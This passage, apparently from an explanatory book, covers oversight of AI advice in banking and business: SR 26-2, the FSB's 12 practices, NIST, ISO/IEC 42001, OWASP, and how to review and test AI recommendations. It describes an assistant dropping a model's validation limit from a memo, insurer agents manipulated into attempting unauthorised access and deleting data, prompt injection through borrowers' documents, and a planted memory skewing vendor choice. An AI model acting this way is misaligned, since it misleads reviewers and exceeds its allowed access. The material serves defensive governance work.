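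SR 11-7 was also guidance rather than law, but at least some banks seem to have treated parts of it as compulsory. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance didn't require community banks to validate their models every year. A supervisor can therefore influence a bank strongly without a binding rule, and the promise not to criticise may change banks' behaviour more than the new definition.

The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, so the general guidance now has to cover them.

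### The score is covered and the memo is not

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Older forms of AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, remain covered.

Suppose the pump manufacturer asks its bank for a $12 million loan. A credit model estimates a 2% chance of default. The bank's validators have tested this model only on loans below $5 million and recorded this limit. An assistant reads the score and the company's accounts, then drafts a memo recommending approval. The memo gives the 2% figure but leaves out the limit.

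SR 26-2 covers the credit model. It also covers the decision to use the model for a much larger loan, because the agencies say that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds risk. It does not cover the assistant, even though the assistant removed the warning. If the loan officer reads only the memo, she learns the findings of the bank's careful validation from a summary that nobody had to validate.

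A bank could reduce this problem without waiting for new guidance. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that users of a model's output benefit from "understanding and communicating limitations". The bank could therefore require every memo that quotes the score to state the score's limitations. This requirement would cover only the score, so the assistant could still misread the accounts or follow an instruction hidden in a document from the borrower.

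Banks are still expected to control the assistant even though the guidance excludes it. The same footnote tells them to let their own risk management and governance practices determine the controls for excluded tools. This lets a well-run bank design suitable controls but gives a careless one very little direction.

SR 11-7 might not have covered the memo either, since its definition of a model required numerical output. It would have been more likely to cover an assistant that rated borrowers from 1 to 10. SR 26-2 excludes that assistant too, because the exclusion depends on the technology rather than on how the output is used. An older kind of tool would fall under the guidance even if it gave the same borrower the same rating.

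The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and wouldn't itself bring the assistant under the guidance.

### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters. Its final report of October 15, 2026 covers all types of AI and all types of financial institution. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the report's 12 practices, four for the whole organisation and eight for particular uses of AI. The practices are voluntary, and a small firm or a low-risk use may need less than a large bank's critical functions do.

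The right column of the table applies each practice to the bank's memo-writing assistant. These applications are illustrations rather than the FSB's own examples.

| Practice | What it could mean for the credit memo |
|---|---|
| Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether AI may draft credit memos at all |
| Governance and accountability | A named person answers for the assistant |
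| AI risk management | The bank records where it uses the assistant and what could go wrong |
| Organisational adaptability | The bank revisits its controls when the provider changes the model |
| Risk assessment | Staff estimate the cost of a wrong memo before launch and again later |
| Technology selection | The bank considers whether a simpler tool would do |
| Data governance | Someone keeps the loan files accurate and complete |
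| Explainability and transparency | Staff can trace the memo's claims, or the bank adds other controls |
| Performance management | The bank tests memos before launch and keeps testing them |
| Human oversight | Supervision matches the risk, complexity and autonomy of the assistant |
| Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to manipulate the memo through a borrower's documents |
| Third-party risk management | The bank checks the provider's performance and plans for its failure |

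All 12 practices can apply to advice, but the examples and the recent changes are mostly about agents. In one case study DIGIT describes, a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files.

Interest in agents explains some of this emphasis. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector reported adopting agents, although more than half of those were only running pilots. Advice is also a significant use of AI. The FSB's June consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), reports that banks already use traditional AI in credit risk but are more cautious about using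 AI for core financial decisions in customer-facing business.

#### Human oversight

The FSB's June draft suggested human approval for AI agents' high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size. CNA reports that the FSB has since strengthened its recommendations on agents. In the final text, the FSB describes more intensive human oversight as critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval.

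Approval triggers do little for advice. The memo always goes to a loan officer, so a trigger would only require a step that already happens. It wouldn't give her more time or restore the missing limit.

According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the FSB's final report ties the intensity of oversight to how material and risky a use is, and to the AI's autonomy, complexity and explainability. An assistant that drafts loan memos has almost no autonomy, which a bank could take as a reason for light oversight even if officers approve nearly everything the assistant recommends. None of these factors directly measures how much people rely on the output. The bank can correct for this when it assesses materiality, by checking how often loan decisions differ from the memo's recommendation.

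#### "Synthetic employees"

In June the FSB suggested that firms could treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to cover them. This makes some sense, because firms already know how to limit a new employee's access, supervise her work and remove her permissions when she leaves.

The FSB dropped the idea from the final report. It now advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another reason for caution: an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A manager can usually predict the behaviour of an employee she has supervised for a year, but she has less reason to trust her predictions about an AI system that its provider has just updated.

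The removal also helps with advice, although the FSB's wording refers to agents. A loan officer who thinks of the assistant as a junior analyst may check its work less carefully, like the managers in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, assuming it would have mentioned anything important.

#### Explainability and outside providers

The FSB asks firms to understand how AI systems differ in explainability. Where appropriate and feasible, they should choose a more explainable system or consider compensating controls, and adapt what they disclose to different audiences. For the bank, a compensating control could be a person who checks the memo's figures against the accounts.

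A bank can easily confuse an explainable system with one that writes explanations. In a simple credit model, a validator can see how much each late payment lowers the score. A language model's written reasons don't show the validator how much each input affected its recommendation. The MIT Solve experiment suggests that a bank that followed the FSB's practice by adding a rationale to every memo could even make its loan officers easier to mislead.

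The FSB's concerns about outside providers include performance, transparency, data quality, business continuity and concentration in the supply chain. An outage at a shared provider can stop many banks from working on the same day, but a shared source of advice can also cause harm while its systems are running normally. If ten banks use assistants built on one model, and that model underestimates the risk of commercial property loans, all ten may lend too much to the same kind of borrower, and each bank's own records might look fine until property prices fall.

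#### How would anyone know the practices worked?

Some respondents to the June draft wanted more guidance on evidence. Certavixx Technologies argued that the FSB described controls without stating how a bank or its supervisor could verify that they had worked. The company warned of frameworks "adopted in policy and absent in operation", and proposed a structured case for each important system before launch, revalidation after defined changes, and records linking each practice to evidence. Andrew J. Devin, responding as an individual, asked the FSB to specify what evidence makes an important AI-assisted decision defensible.

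The objection is a good one, because a bank can show a supervisor its oversight policy, its list of AI systems and 5,000 signed memos without showing that a loan officer ever caught a mistake. DIGIT reports that the FSB added material on documentation and transparency after the consultation. Better records would make it easier to investigate a bad loan, but they would reveal little about whether the review works if they contained only a signature and a timestamp.

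### Standards for any kind of firm

The pump manufacturer isn't a bank, so neither SR 26-2 nor the FSB's report is written for it, but it could use more general standards. Three well-known ones differ in how directly they deal with bad advice and in whether an outsider can check compliance.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In it, NIST asks organisations to define who oversees an AI system, and to define, assess and document the oversight process. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which covers advice more directly. One of its 12 risk categories, "human-AI configuration", includes automation bias and overreliance, where people trust AI too much, and algorithmic aversion, where they trust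 it too little. The profile also covers invented content, prompt injection and data poisoning.

NIST doesn't certify firms against the framework. A consultant can compare the pump manufacturer's practices with it and write a report, but two consultants could reasonably reach different conclusions, because under the framework each organisation decides how much risk it will accept.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. Its controls include recording where data came from, keeping event logs, managing suppliers and defining responsible use. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

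An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to the management system, not to any particular recommendation. An auditor might confirm that the manufacturer has a procedure for reviewing supplier memos, that staff completed their training, and that someone investigates complaints. The manufacturer could pass the audit and still choose Arden because of a quality certificate for the wrong factory. The standard sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that reviewers must catch. A buyer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on a vendor's website should also check its scope, because it may cover only part of the company.

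OWASP's lists are the most specific about manipulation. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first and includes poisoned training data and weaknesses in the systems that retrieve documents. Its separate list for agents covers poisoned memory. Overreliance, where users trust false output without verifying it, had its own entry in the 2023 list for language-model applications, but in 2025 OWASP moved it into an entry on misinformation. The move makes some sense for software developers, who can do more about false output than about a manager's habits, but a security team skimming the headings could miss overreliance.

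OWASP doesn't certify firms against these lists either. But an engineer can turn many of the entries into tests with clear results, for example by hiding an instruction in a supplier's bid and checking whether the assistant follows it. That test gives more evidence about the bearings memo than an ISO certificate does, although it covers only the attack the engineer thought of.

The manufacturer could sensibly use ISO/IEC 42001 to assign responsibilities, NIST's profile to list what might go wrong, and OWASP's lists to plan security tests. Someone would still have to measure whether the purchasing manager notices a bad memo.

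### Flexible principles or stricter rules?

In its June draft, the FSB favoured approaches that are proportionate to risk and technology-neutral, and said the 12 practices weren't meant to be prescriptive. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) welcomed the consultation in a July letter. Financial firms have an interest in flexible principles because they would have to pay for stricter rules, but the case for flexibility could still be sound.

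Proportionality can improve control. For example, a bank with ten validators who each work 45 weeks a year has 450 weeks of validation time. If it has 400 models and a proper validation takes two weeks on average, validating every model annually would take 800 weeks, so the validators would have to rush. If the bank instead spends six weeks on each of its 60 most important models, it uses 360 weeks and has 90 left to monitor the other 340. Requiring equal treatment would produce more validation reports but probably worse validation of the models that could cause the largest losses.

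Rules can also reduce control by adding work during review. Suppose a loan officer has 30 minutes for each memo, and a new rule requires a form that takes 12. Unless the bank gives her more time, she has 18 minutes left to read the accounts, so her review will get worse even though the bank's file looks better. The MIT Solve result is evidence that a sensible-sounding requirement, such as a written explanation for every recommendation, can backfire.

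This doesn't show that leaving firms alone works better. The bank in the calculation decides which 60 models are important, and it may be tempted to leave out models that would be awkward to examine. It could also class the memo-writing assistant as a clerical tool, even though Deloitte's false references came from work that looked just as clerical.

SR 11-7 offers some support for principles-based guidance, because supervisors kept it for 15 years while banks' models became much more complicated. But that doesn't prove it prevented losses, since nobody can observe how the same banks would have done under stricter rules or none. SR 26-2 departs from the technology neutrality that the FSB favoured. Neutral guidance would treat a credit score and a credit memo alike if both had the same influence on the loan.

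Voluntary practices may in effect become compulsory. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a law firm's note on the June draft, describes the 12 practices as ones that firms can consider adopting. But the draft also "strongly encouraged" boards and senior managers to refer to them, and a supervisor could come to judge firms against them. A bank that ignored all 12 might then have to explain itself after a large loss, even though it broke no rule. This would put some pressure on careless banks, but they would learn what the supervisor expected only after something had gone wrong.

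The stronger case is for supervisors to set strict requirements for what a bank must show but let the bank decide how to meet them. For a memo-writing assistant that influences large loans, a supervisor could require evidence of how often the memos are wrong and how many of the errors the bank's officers catch, while letting the bank choose its own forms, software and committee structure. Producing this evidence would cost a small lender more relative to its size, so a supervisor might reasonably limit the requirement to loans that could seriously damage the lender.

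## How can a firm review recommendations before acting on them?

A banking supervisor can ask a bank to prove that its loan officers catch bad AI advice. Any firm that relies on such advice should want to know whether its own staff do the same, and collecting their signatures isn't enough to find out.

Suppose the pump manufacturer wants a cloud provider to host its design files and factory software for three years. The chief financial officer (CFO) asks her AI assistant to compare three providers. It drafts a memo recommending Relecloud, the fictitious company in Microsoft's example, at $1.2 million a year. The other two providers, Northgate and Halden, are also fictitious, as are the prices.

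The table lists the steps in order. "Advice only" means the step is based on expert opinion or reasoning and has not been tested to see whether it improves decisions.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| List the decisions that AI advice touches | Advice only |
| Rank them | Advice only, with cost models that use illustrative numbers |
| Name a decision owner | Advice only |
| Keep a provenance record | One use tested, on simulated errors |
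| Have the reviewer write a view first | Partly tested: executives did this, and those who consulted ChatGPT still ended up less accurate |
| Open the sources | Tested on AI models that checked claims before ranking products, not on human reviewers |
| Ask for the strongest rejected option | Advice only |
| Get an independent check | Partly tested: discussion with colleagues improved forecasts of one share price |
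| Measure the review with seeded errors | Researchers have planted errors in experiments, but the benefit to a firm is untested |
| Adjust how much authority the advice gets | Tested in simulations |
| Respond to manipulated advice | Advice only |

Firms publish little about how they carry out these steps. When Deloitte corrected its Australian report, it did not disclose what share of errors its checks catch. Anthropic did not disclose this either when it published its R&D Automation Index.

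### Which decisions does AI advice touch?

To find the decisions that AI influenced, the manufacturer can list the contracts, hires, prices and investments that people approved last quarter, then ask each approver what they read beforehand and whether an AI tool wrote, ranked or summarised any of it. This works better than starting from a list of the firm's AI software, which would miss many of these decisions. For example, the CFO's AI assistant came with the office software, and an engineer may have asked a free chatbot on his phone which provider to choose.

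Security teams call the use of unapproved tools "shadow AI", and the FSB's June draft includes measures to monitor, prevent and remedy it. Darapaneni and colleagues describe how Samsung banned a public chatbot in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential source code into it. A ban may protect secrets, but it also gives employees a reason to hide advice they have used. The manufacturer will get more honest answers if it promises not to punish anyone for them. Network logs can show which company computers connected to an assistant, but they miss personal phones and don't show which decision the advice influenced.

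The firm also needs a rule for when a chat matters enough to list. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that an AI output becomes a record once someone stores it outside the session, sends it to a person who didn't request it, or relies on it. Under this rule, the CFO's comparison is a draft while she reads it on her screen and becomes a record when she emails the memo to the head of IT.

### Which ones deserve a full review?

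The manufacturer can rank its decisions by how much a mistake would cost, whether the decision could be reversed, and how much outside text the assistant read before making its recommendation.

| Decision | Cost of bad advice | Can the firm undo it? | Outside content | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a newsletter | Small | Mostly | Little | Ordinary proofreading |
| Design tool at $200 a month | About $600 | Yes, in any month | Vendor pages, forums | Check a sample |
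| Which of 40 suppliers to invite to bid | Moderate and hard to notice | Until the tender closes | Supplier websites | Check who was left out |
| Three-year cloud contract | About $1.5 million | Only by paying to leave | Vendor pages, blogs, stored memory | Full |
| Shortlist of job applicants | Serious for applicants, with legal risk | Rarely | CVs | Full, regardless of cost |

A decision that relies on outside content ranks higher because an outsider can aim an error at the most profitable target. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that whether an action is reversible depends on its effects in the world rather than in the database, since people may already have read an email that the sender recalls. Similarly, the manufacturer might cancel a contract and find that the losing bidder has withdrawn its offer.

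A full review is worth its cost if the errors it prevents are worth more than the reviewer's time and the good options the reviewer wrongly rejects:

net benefit = (chance advice is wrong × catch rate × loss avoided) − (chance advice is sound × false rejection rate × cost of losing it) − cost of the review

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch 40% of those, and they also reject 5% of sound ones. For the cloud contract, catching an error saves $1.5 million, so review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $1.5 million = $30,000. If rejecting a sound choice costs $100,000, review also loses an average of 0.95 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $4,750. That leaves about $25,000 for the review, enough for a good engineer to spend a week or two on it. For the design tool, review saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $600 = $12, which wouldn't pay for half an hour. The firm should let employees choose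 such tools and check a sample.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a related model for AI agents, which also applies to advice if *a* is the share of recommendations a firm adopts without review:

average cost = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed recommendation, and β measures how far errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the firm should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, it can be cheapest to review only some recommendations. With β = 1.5 and *h* at 30% of *c*, the cheapest policy is to adopt 78% of recommendations unreviewed. With *h* at 80% of *c*, that share falls to 8%.

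Darapaneni and colleagues call this a conceptual model and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. The model also assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm, so it greatly overstates the value of review when reviewers miss 60% of errors.

The book also applies a spending limit from Gordon and Loeb's work on security, which found that under broad assumptions a firm should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects. For the cloud contract, the expected loss is 5% of $1.5 million, or $75,000, so the limit is about $28,000. Gordon and Loeb studied computer security, and extending their result to AI is the book's own idea, but the figure is at least a useful warning against overlong reviews, such as a six-month committee.

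Checking samples takes little work, and repeated checks are more likely to find a lasting fault. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those. The auditor has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of finding a particular fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. A hidden instruction that skews the choice of every small software tool would also be a lasting fault, so the manufacturer could find it without reviewing each purchase.

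### Who owns the decision, and what goes on file?

The head of IT owns the cloud decision. She understands the requirements and has the authority to refuse, but the CFO who commissioned the memo outranks her. The chief executive should therefore confirm in writing that she can reject Relecloud or delay the contract.

To review the memo, she appoints an engineer who had no part in preparing it. Before he starts, the CFO saves the material for the provenance record, which shows where the recommendation came from and what happened to it afterwards.

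| Field | Entry for the cloud contract |
|---|---|
| Decision | Provider, term and price; the owner's name; the date |
| Question | The CFO's exact words and the whole conversation |
| System | Assistant, model version if shown, and whether web search was on |
| Instructions and memory | Standing instructions and a copy of every stored memory |
| Sources | Each page and file used, who wrote it, when the assistant read it, and a saved copy |
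| Edits | The assistant's original memo and every later version |
| Conditions | Assumptions, doubts and missing information |
| Review | The engineer's first view, his findings, and his reasons for agreeing or disagreeing |
| Outcome | The final choice, and later the actual costs and outages |

Saving the sources is urgent because a vendor can change its website the day after the assistant reads it. The CFO also won't be able to fill in every field of the record, because a general-purpose assistant may not show its provider's hidden instructions or the pages it found but didn't use. The CFO should mark those fields as unknown.

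The record helps the firm work out what went wrong. If the memo omits a charge for leaving Relecloud, the assistant either never found the clause or misread it. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest checking whether the retrieved passages contained what the answer needed, and then whether the answer followed from them. They tried this on 600 simulated wrong answers and identified the planted cause 91% of the time. The test used synthetic scores, so real answers may be harder to diagnose.

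They also recommend labelling each instruction with its origin and keeping the label through every summary. Labelling claims the same way would help too. If a claim about reliability came from Relecloud's marketing page, the words "according to Relecloud" should still be in the memo when it reaches the head of IT.

Keeping everything forever is also risky, because the files may contain personal data or trade secrets. Darapaneni and colleagues would keep the structure of each exchange but store most of the text only as a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. They would keep the full text only where someone relied on the output or a reviewer had to examine it. A hash can prove that a saved page is unaltered, but nobody can reconstruct the page from it, so the manufacturer needs full copies for the cloud contract.

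### Reviewing the cloud memo

The engineer first reads the requirements and the three bids without the memo. He writes down that he prefers Northgate, that he is about 65% sure, and that a price difference of more than 10% would change his mind. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend this kind of independent judgement. The step won't work if the CFO has already told him who won.

Next he reads the memo and opens its sources. He doesn't have time to check all 30 claims, so he picks those that would change the decision if they were false. The price is correct. The memo's statement that customers can "leave at any time" comes from Relecloud's website, but the draft contract requires a customer who leaves after one year to pay another $1.2 million. An "independent" comparison of the three providers comes from a company that earns commission on Relecloud's sales.

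He then asks for the best case for the strongest rejected option, Northgate at $1.3 million a year with the right to leave at the end of any year. The assistant can write this case, but it would use the same sources and memory as before, so he also asks Northgate for its own.

Relecloud costs $300,000 less than Northgate if the manufacturer stays for three years. If the manufacturer leaves after one year, Relecloud costs $2.4 million and Northgate costs $1.3 million, so Northgate is $1.1 million cheaper. If those are the only two possibilities, Relecloud is cheaper on average only when the chance of leaving is below 0.3 / (0.3 + 1.1), or about 21%. The choice depends mostly on whether the firm will want to leave, although the memo presented it as a matter of price.

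Finally, he needs a check that doesn't share the memo's inputs. The FSB says in its June draft that comparing a model's output with another source is most helpful when that source uses different data or methods, especially when there are few results to learn from. That applies here because the manufacturer won't know for years whether the contract was a good one. The engineer runs part of the factory software on both services for two weeks and measures the cost and speed, which no blog post can alter.

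The security team also asks the CFO's original question ten times with her assistant's memory on and ten times with it off. The assistant recommends Relecloud nine times with memory and three times without. If memory made no difference, a gap this large would occur only about 2% of the time. The team opens the memory settings and finds an entry, dated six weeks before the memo, that calls Relecloud the best provider for large companies.

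The engineer recommends Northgate and gives his reasons. Darapaneni and colleagues would require written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, which keeps agreement from being the easier option.

### How many errors get past the reviewers?

The engineer caught a serious mistake, but one success doesn't show how often the firm's reviews work. For example, if 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch 40% of those, they stop 20 and let 30 pass. If they also reject 5% of the 950 sound recommendations, the firm loses about 48 good ones.

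A second reviewer who works independently and also catches 40% of errors stops 12 of the remaining 30, leaving 18. But two people who read the same AI summary can miss the same mistakes. Suppose 25 of the 50 errors can't be detected from the summary, and each reviewer catches 80% of the other 25. The first reviewer still catches 20 of the 50, or 40%. Only 5 of the remaining 30 are detectable, and the second reviewer catches 4 of them, leaving 26.

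| Result per 1,000 recommendations | No review | One reviewer | Two independent reviewers | Two who read the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations adopted | 50 | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | 48 | 93 | 48 to 93 |

In these figures, either reviewer can reject a recommendation. The first reviewer rejects about 2.4 sound recommendations for each error caught, so the review is worthwhile only if acting on a bad recommendation costs at least 2.4 times as much as losing a good one, before counting the reviewer's time. For the second independent reviewer, the ratio rises to about 3.8. A firm may therefore gain more from giving one reviewer the original documents than from adding a second reviewer.

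The manufacturer doesn't know its real catch rate, but it can estimate it with a seeded-error test, placing known wrong recommendations among real ones. Airports do something similar when they add fictional images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%. The Wilson method, a standard way to find the uncertainty in a proportion, gives this 95% interval:

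[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.4, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so between 23 and 36 of the 50 real errors might get through. Catching 80 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 33% to 47%. A small test can show that review is nearly absent, but not whether a training course raised the catch rate from 40% to 45%.

The test's value depends on how closely its errors resemble real ones, such as a certificate for the wrong factory or a memo based on a seller's disguised advertisement. Including several types of error also shows which types reviewers miss. In the example of the shared summary, reviewers who catch 20 of 50 errors could have caught 20 of the 25 visible ones and none of the 25 that the summary hides. Telling them to concentrate wouldn't help them catch the hidden errors.

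Someone outside the department should keep the list of seeded errors and make sure the firm doesn't act on any that reviewers approve. The firm should also spread the errors over time, because adding 50 errors to 1,000 real recommendations raises the share of wrong ones from 5% to about 9.5%, and reviewers who notice this may become more careful than usual. The firm can't put a fake $3.6 million contract into a live tender, so for rare decisions it would have to use altered versions of old cases, which reviewers may recognise as tests.

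### What does a low override rate mean?

Override rates are easier to collect than catch rates, since a firm only has to count how often reviewers reject or change a recommendation. But two departments with the same override rate can be in very different situations. Each department below receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 20, or 2%.

| | Purchasing | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
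| Wrong ones overridden | 8 | 2 |
| Sound ones overridden | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong ones adopted | 2 | 98 |
| Expected catches among 50 seeded errors | 40 | 1 |

A firm's purchasing department might have a good model and attentive reviewers, while its marketing department has a poor model and reviewers who reject 2% of recommendations more or less at random. The firm can quickly tell the two apart by planting known errors among the recommendations, because marketing's reviewers will catch only about 2% of them and purchasing's will catch far more.

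The FSB's June draft advises firms to track overrides and look for patterns in them. For AI agents, it suggests investigating people who approve everything and people who override so often that something must be wrong with the agent. Both are sensible reasons to investigate, but the override rate alone isn't enough to reach a conclusion. Setting a target override rate would make matters worse, because a reviewer who must override 5% of recommendations can do so by rejecting good ones. The draft also suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their oversight decisions, which a firm could measure in one way by using seeded errors.

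A firm can also use a seeded-error test to estimate how many mistakes the model makes. If reviewers catch 40% of seeded errors, and later investigation confirms that they caught 20 real ones, the model probably made about 20 / 0.4 = 50 errors in total. The uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of about 37 to 72. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones, which is likely when an outsider has worked to hide them.

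### Adjusting how much authority the advice gets

Once the manufacturer knows how reliable the advice is, it could decide how much influence to give it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes doing this continuously with Bayesian statistics, which update a belief as evidence arrives. The method blends the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated source, called the reference:

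final decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference

Suppose the manufacturer has signed with Northgate and decides every quarter how many servers to reserve. The assistant recommends 300, and the engineers forecast a need for 200. If α, the AI's share of authority, is 0.4, the firm reserves 240. In effect, α is the weight of advice, except that the firm sets it deliberately instead of leaving it to each manager.

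To choose α, the firm first estimates the conditions it faces. Say demand is either steady or growing fast, and last quarter the firm put the chance of fast growth at 20%. From experience, steady demand speeds up 15% of the time and fast growth continues 90% of the time. Before looking at any new evidence, the chance of fast growth is therefore 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 30%. Dixon's update rule then combines this figure with the AI's evidence:

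new belief in a state = (AI's evidence for it × prior belief in it) / (sum of the same product over all states)

If the AI's evidence favours fast growth by 0.8 to 0.2, the new belief is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%.

The firm also calculates "Belief-at-Risk", which equals H(1 + D)C. H measures uncertainty, from 0 when the firm is sure of one state to 1 when all states seem equally likely. D measures how much the belief has just changed, and C is the expected loss. Suppose H is 0.95, D is 0.44, and the loss would be $100,000 under fast growth and $20,000 under steady demand. Then C is about $70,500, and Belief-at-Risk is about $96,000. The firm uses this value as a penalty that grows with α, not as a forecast of losses, so a higher value normally lowers the AI's authority. The policy picks the α with the best expected result over time, after subtracting this penalty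 and others for operational risk, departing from the reference and intervening.

#### How well did it do?

Dixon tested the policy on simulated investments. The table shows average annual growth over 500 runs.

| Simulated AI | Reference only | AI only | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
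| Excellent | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided most of the damage when the AI failed, but gave up much of the gain when the AI was excellent. With the failing AI, the largest fall in value was 12.5% instead of 34.8%. A firm that had ignored the failing AI would have done about as well, since the policy's advantage over the reference was within the margin of error.

Dixon also compared the policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed share of authority, a rule that relies on the AI when it reports high confidence, and a rule modelled on SR 11-7. In 100 simulations of each situation, Dixon's policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler method that quickly moves decisions back towards the reference scored slightly better. But the scores came from a measure of good governance much like the one the policy was designed to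 maximise. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy's average rank only matched that of the confidence rule.

Further runs used historical market data and stored AI outputs, but Dixon leaves tests on live AI systems to future work.

#### What does the method assume?

The method suits frequent, numerical decisions. It requires a reference that doesn't depend on the AI, conditions whose next state depends only on the present one, and recommendations that a firm can blend. The manufacturer can reserve 240 servers, but it can't sign 40% of a contract with Relecloud. It also chooses a cloud provider only once every few years, so it would have little history from which to judge the AI's reliability on that choice.

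Under this policy, an AI can't gain authority just by claiming to be confident. Dixon proves this for cases where the claim changes nothing else, and the result follows almost directly from how the policy is built. False evidence could still increase the AI's authority, because the update rule uses that evidence directly.

Suppose the assistant concludes from one misleading market report that demand is growing fast, then uses the same report next quarter as if it were new evidence. The firm's belief in fast growth rises from 63% to 87%. Because the firm is now more certain, Belief-at-Risk falls from about $96,000 to $57,000, and the penalty for trusting the AI shrinks when it should grow. Dixon says that other risk measures could replace this one. Changing the measure wouldn't show that both quarters' evidence came from one report, but the provenance record could.

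### What should a firm do after finding manipulation?

The planted memory about Relecloud didn't win the contract, but the CFO had used the same assistant for six weeks. Microsoft tells users to delete memories they don't recognise, but deleting this one straight away would destroy the best evidence of what it said and when it appeared. She should first save a copy of the entry with its date, export her conversations, and let the security team suspend the memory feature. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise recommend that when a firm halts an AI agent, it preserve the agent's state and record why and when it was halted.

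Then the team looks for the source. Microsoft's sample searches for suspicious links cover one week, and users can extend them to 30 days. The CFO clicked the link more than 30 days ago, so the team has to try web proxy logs or her browser history, as Microsoft suggests. The team should also search for the same link across the firm, because other employees may have clicked it.

The team uses the list of decisions that AI advice touches to find those that used the CFO's assistant after the date of the entry. It starts with those about computing, because planted memories rarely affected unrelated topics in experiments. An entry that names a website as a trusted source could have wider effects. Microsoft warns that an assistant may also trust comments that strangers post on the site.

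The search finds three earlier decisions:

- The firm renewed its backup storage with a Relecloud reseller for two years, and can still cancel for a $4,000 fee.
- The CFO gave the board a paper with cost estimates from Relecloud's blog.
- She invited four companies to bid for factory-sensor software, and the tender is still open.

The head of IT should review the storage contract by repeating the comparison without the memory. Manipulated advice isn't always wrong, so if the reseller still offers the best deal, the firm should keep the contract and avoid the fee. The CFO can send the board corrected estimates, but directors may already have acted on the old ones, so she has to ask whether they did. She can also invite bids from companies that the assistant left out of the tender. If the firm can't reverse a decision, it should at least record the loss and watch the contract more closely.

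The manufacturer also shouldn't assume that Relecloud planted the entry, since the link may have come from a marketing agency or a reseller. It should ask Relecloud for an explanation before excluding the company from future tenders. In the meantime, the security team can add a disguised version of the Relecloud memo to the next seeded-error test.
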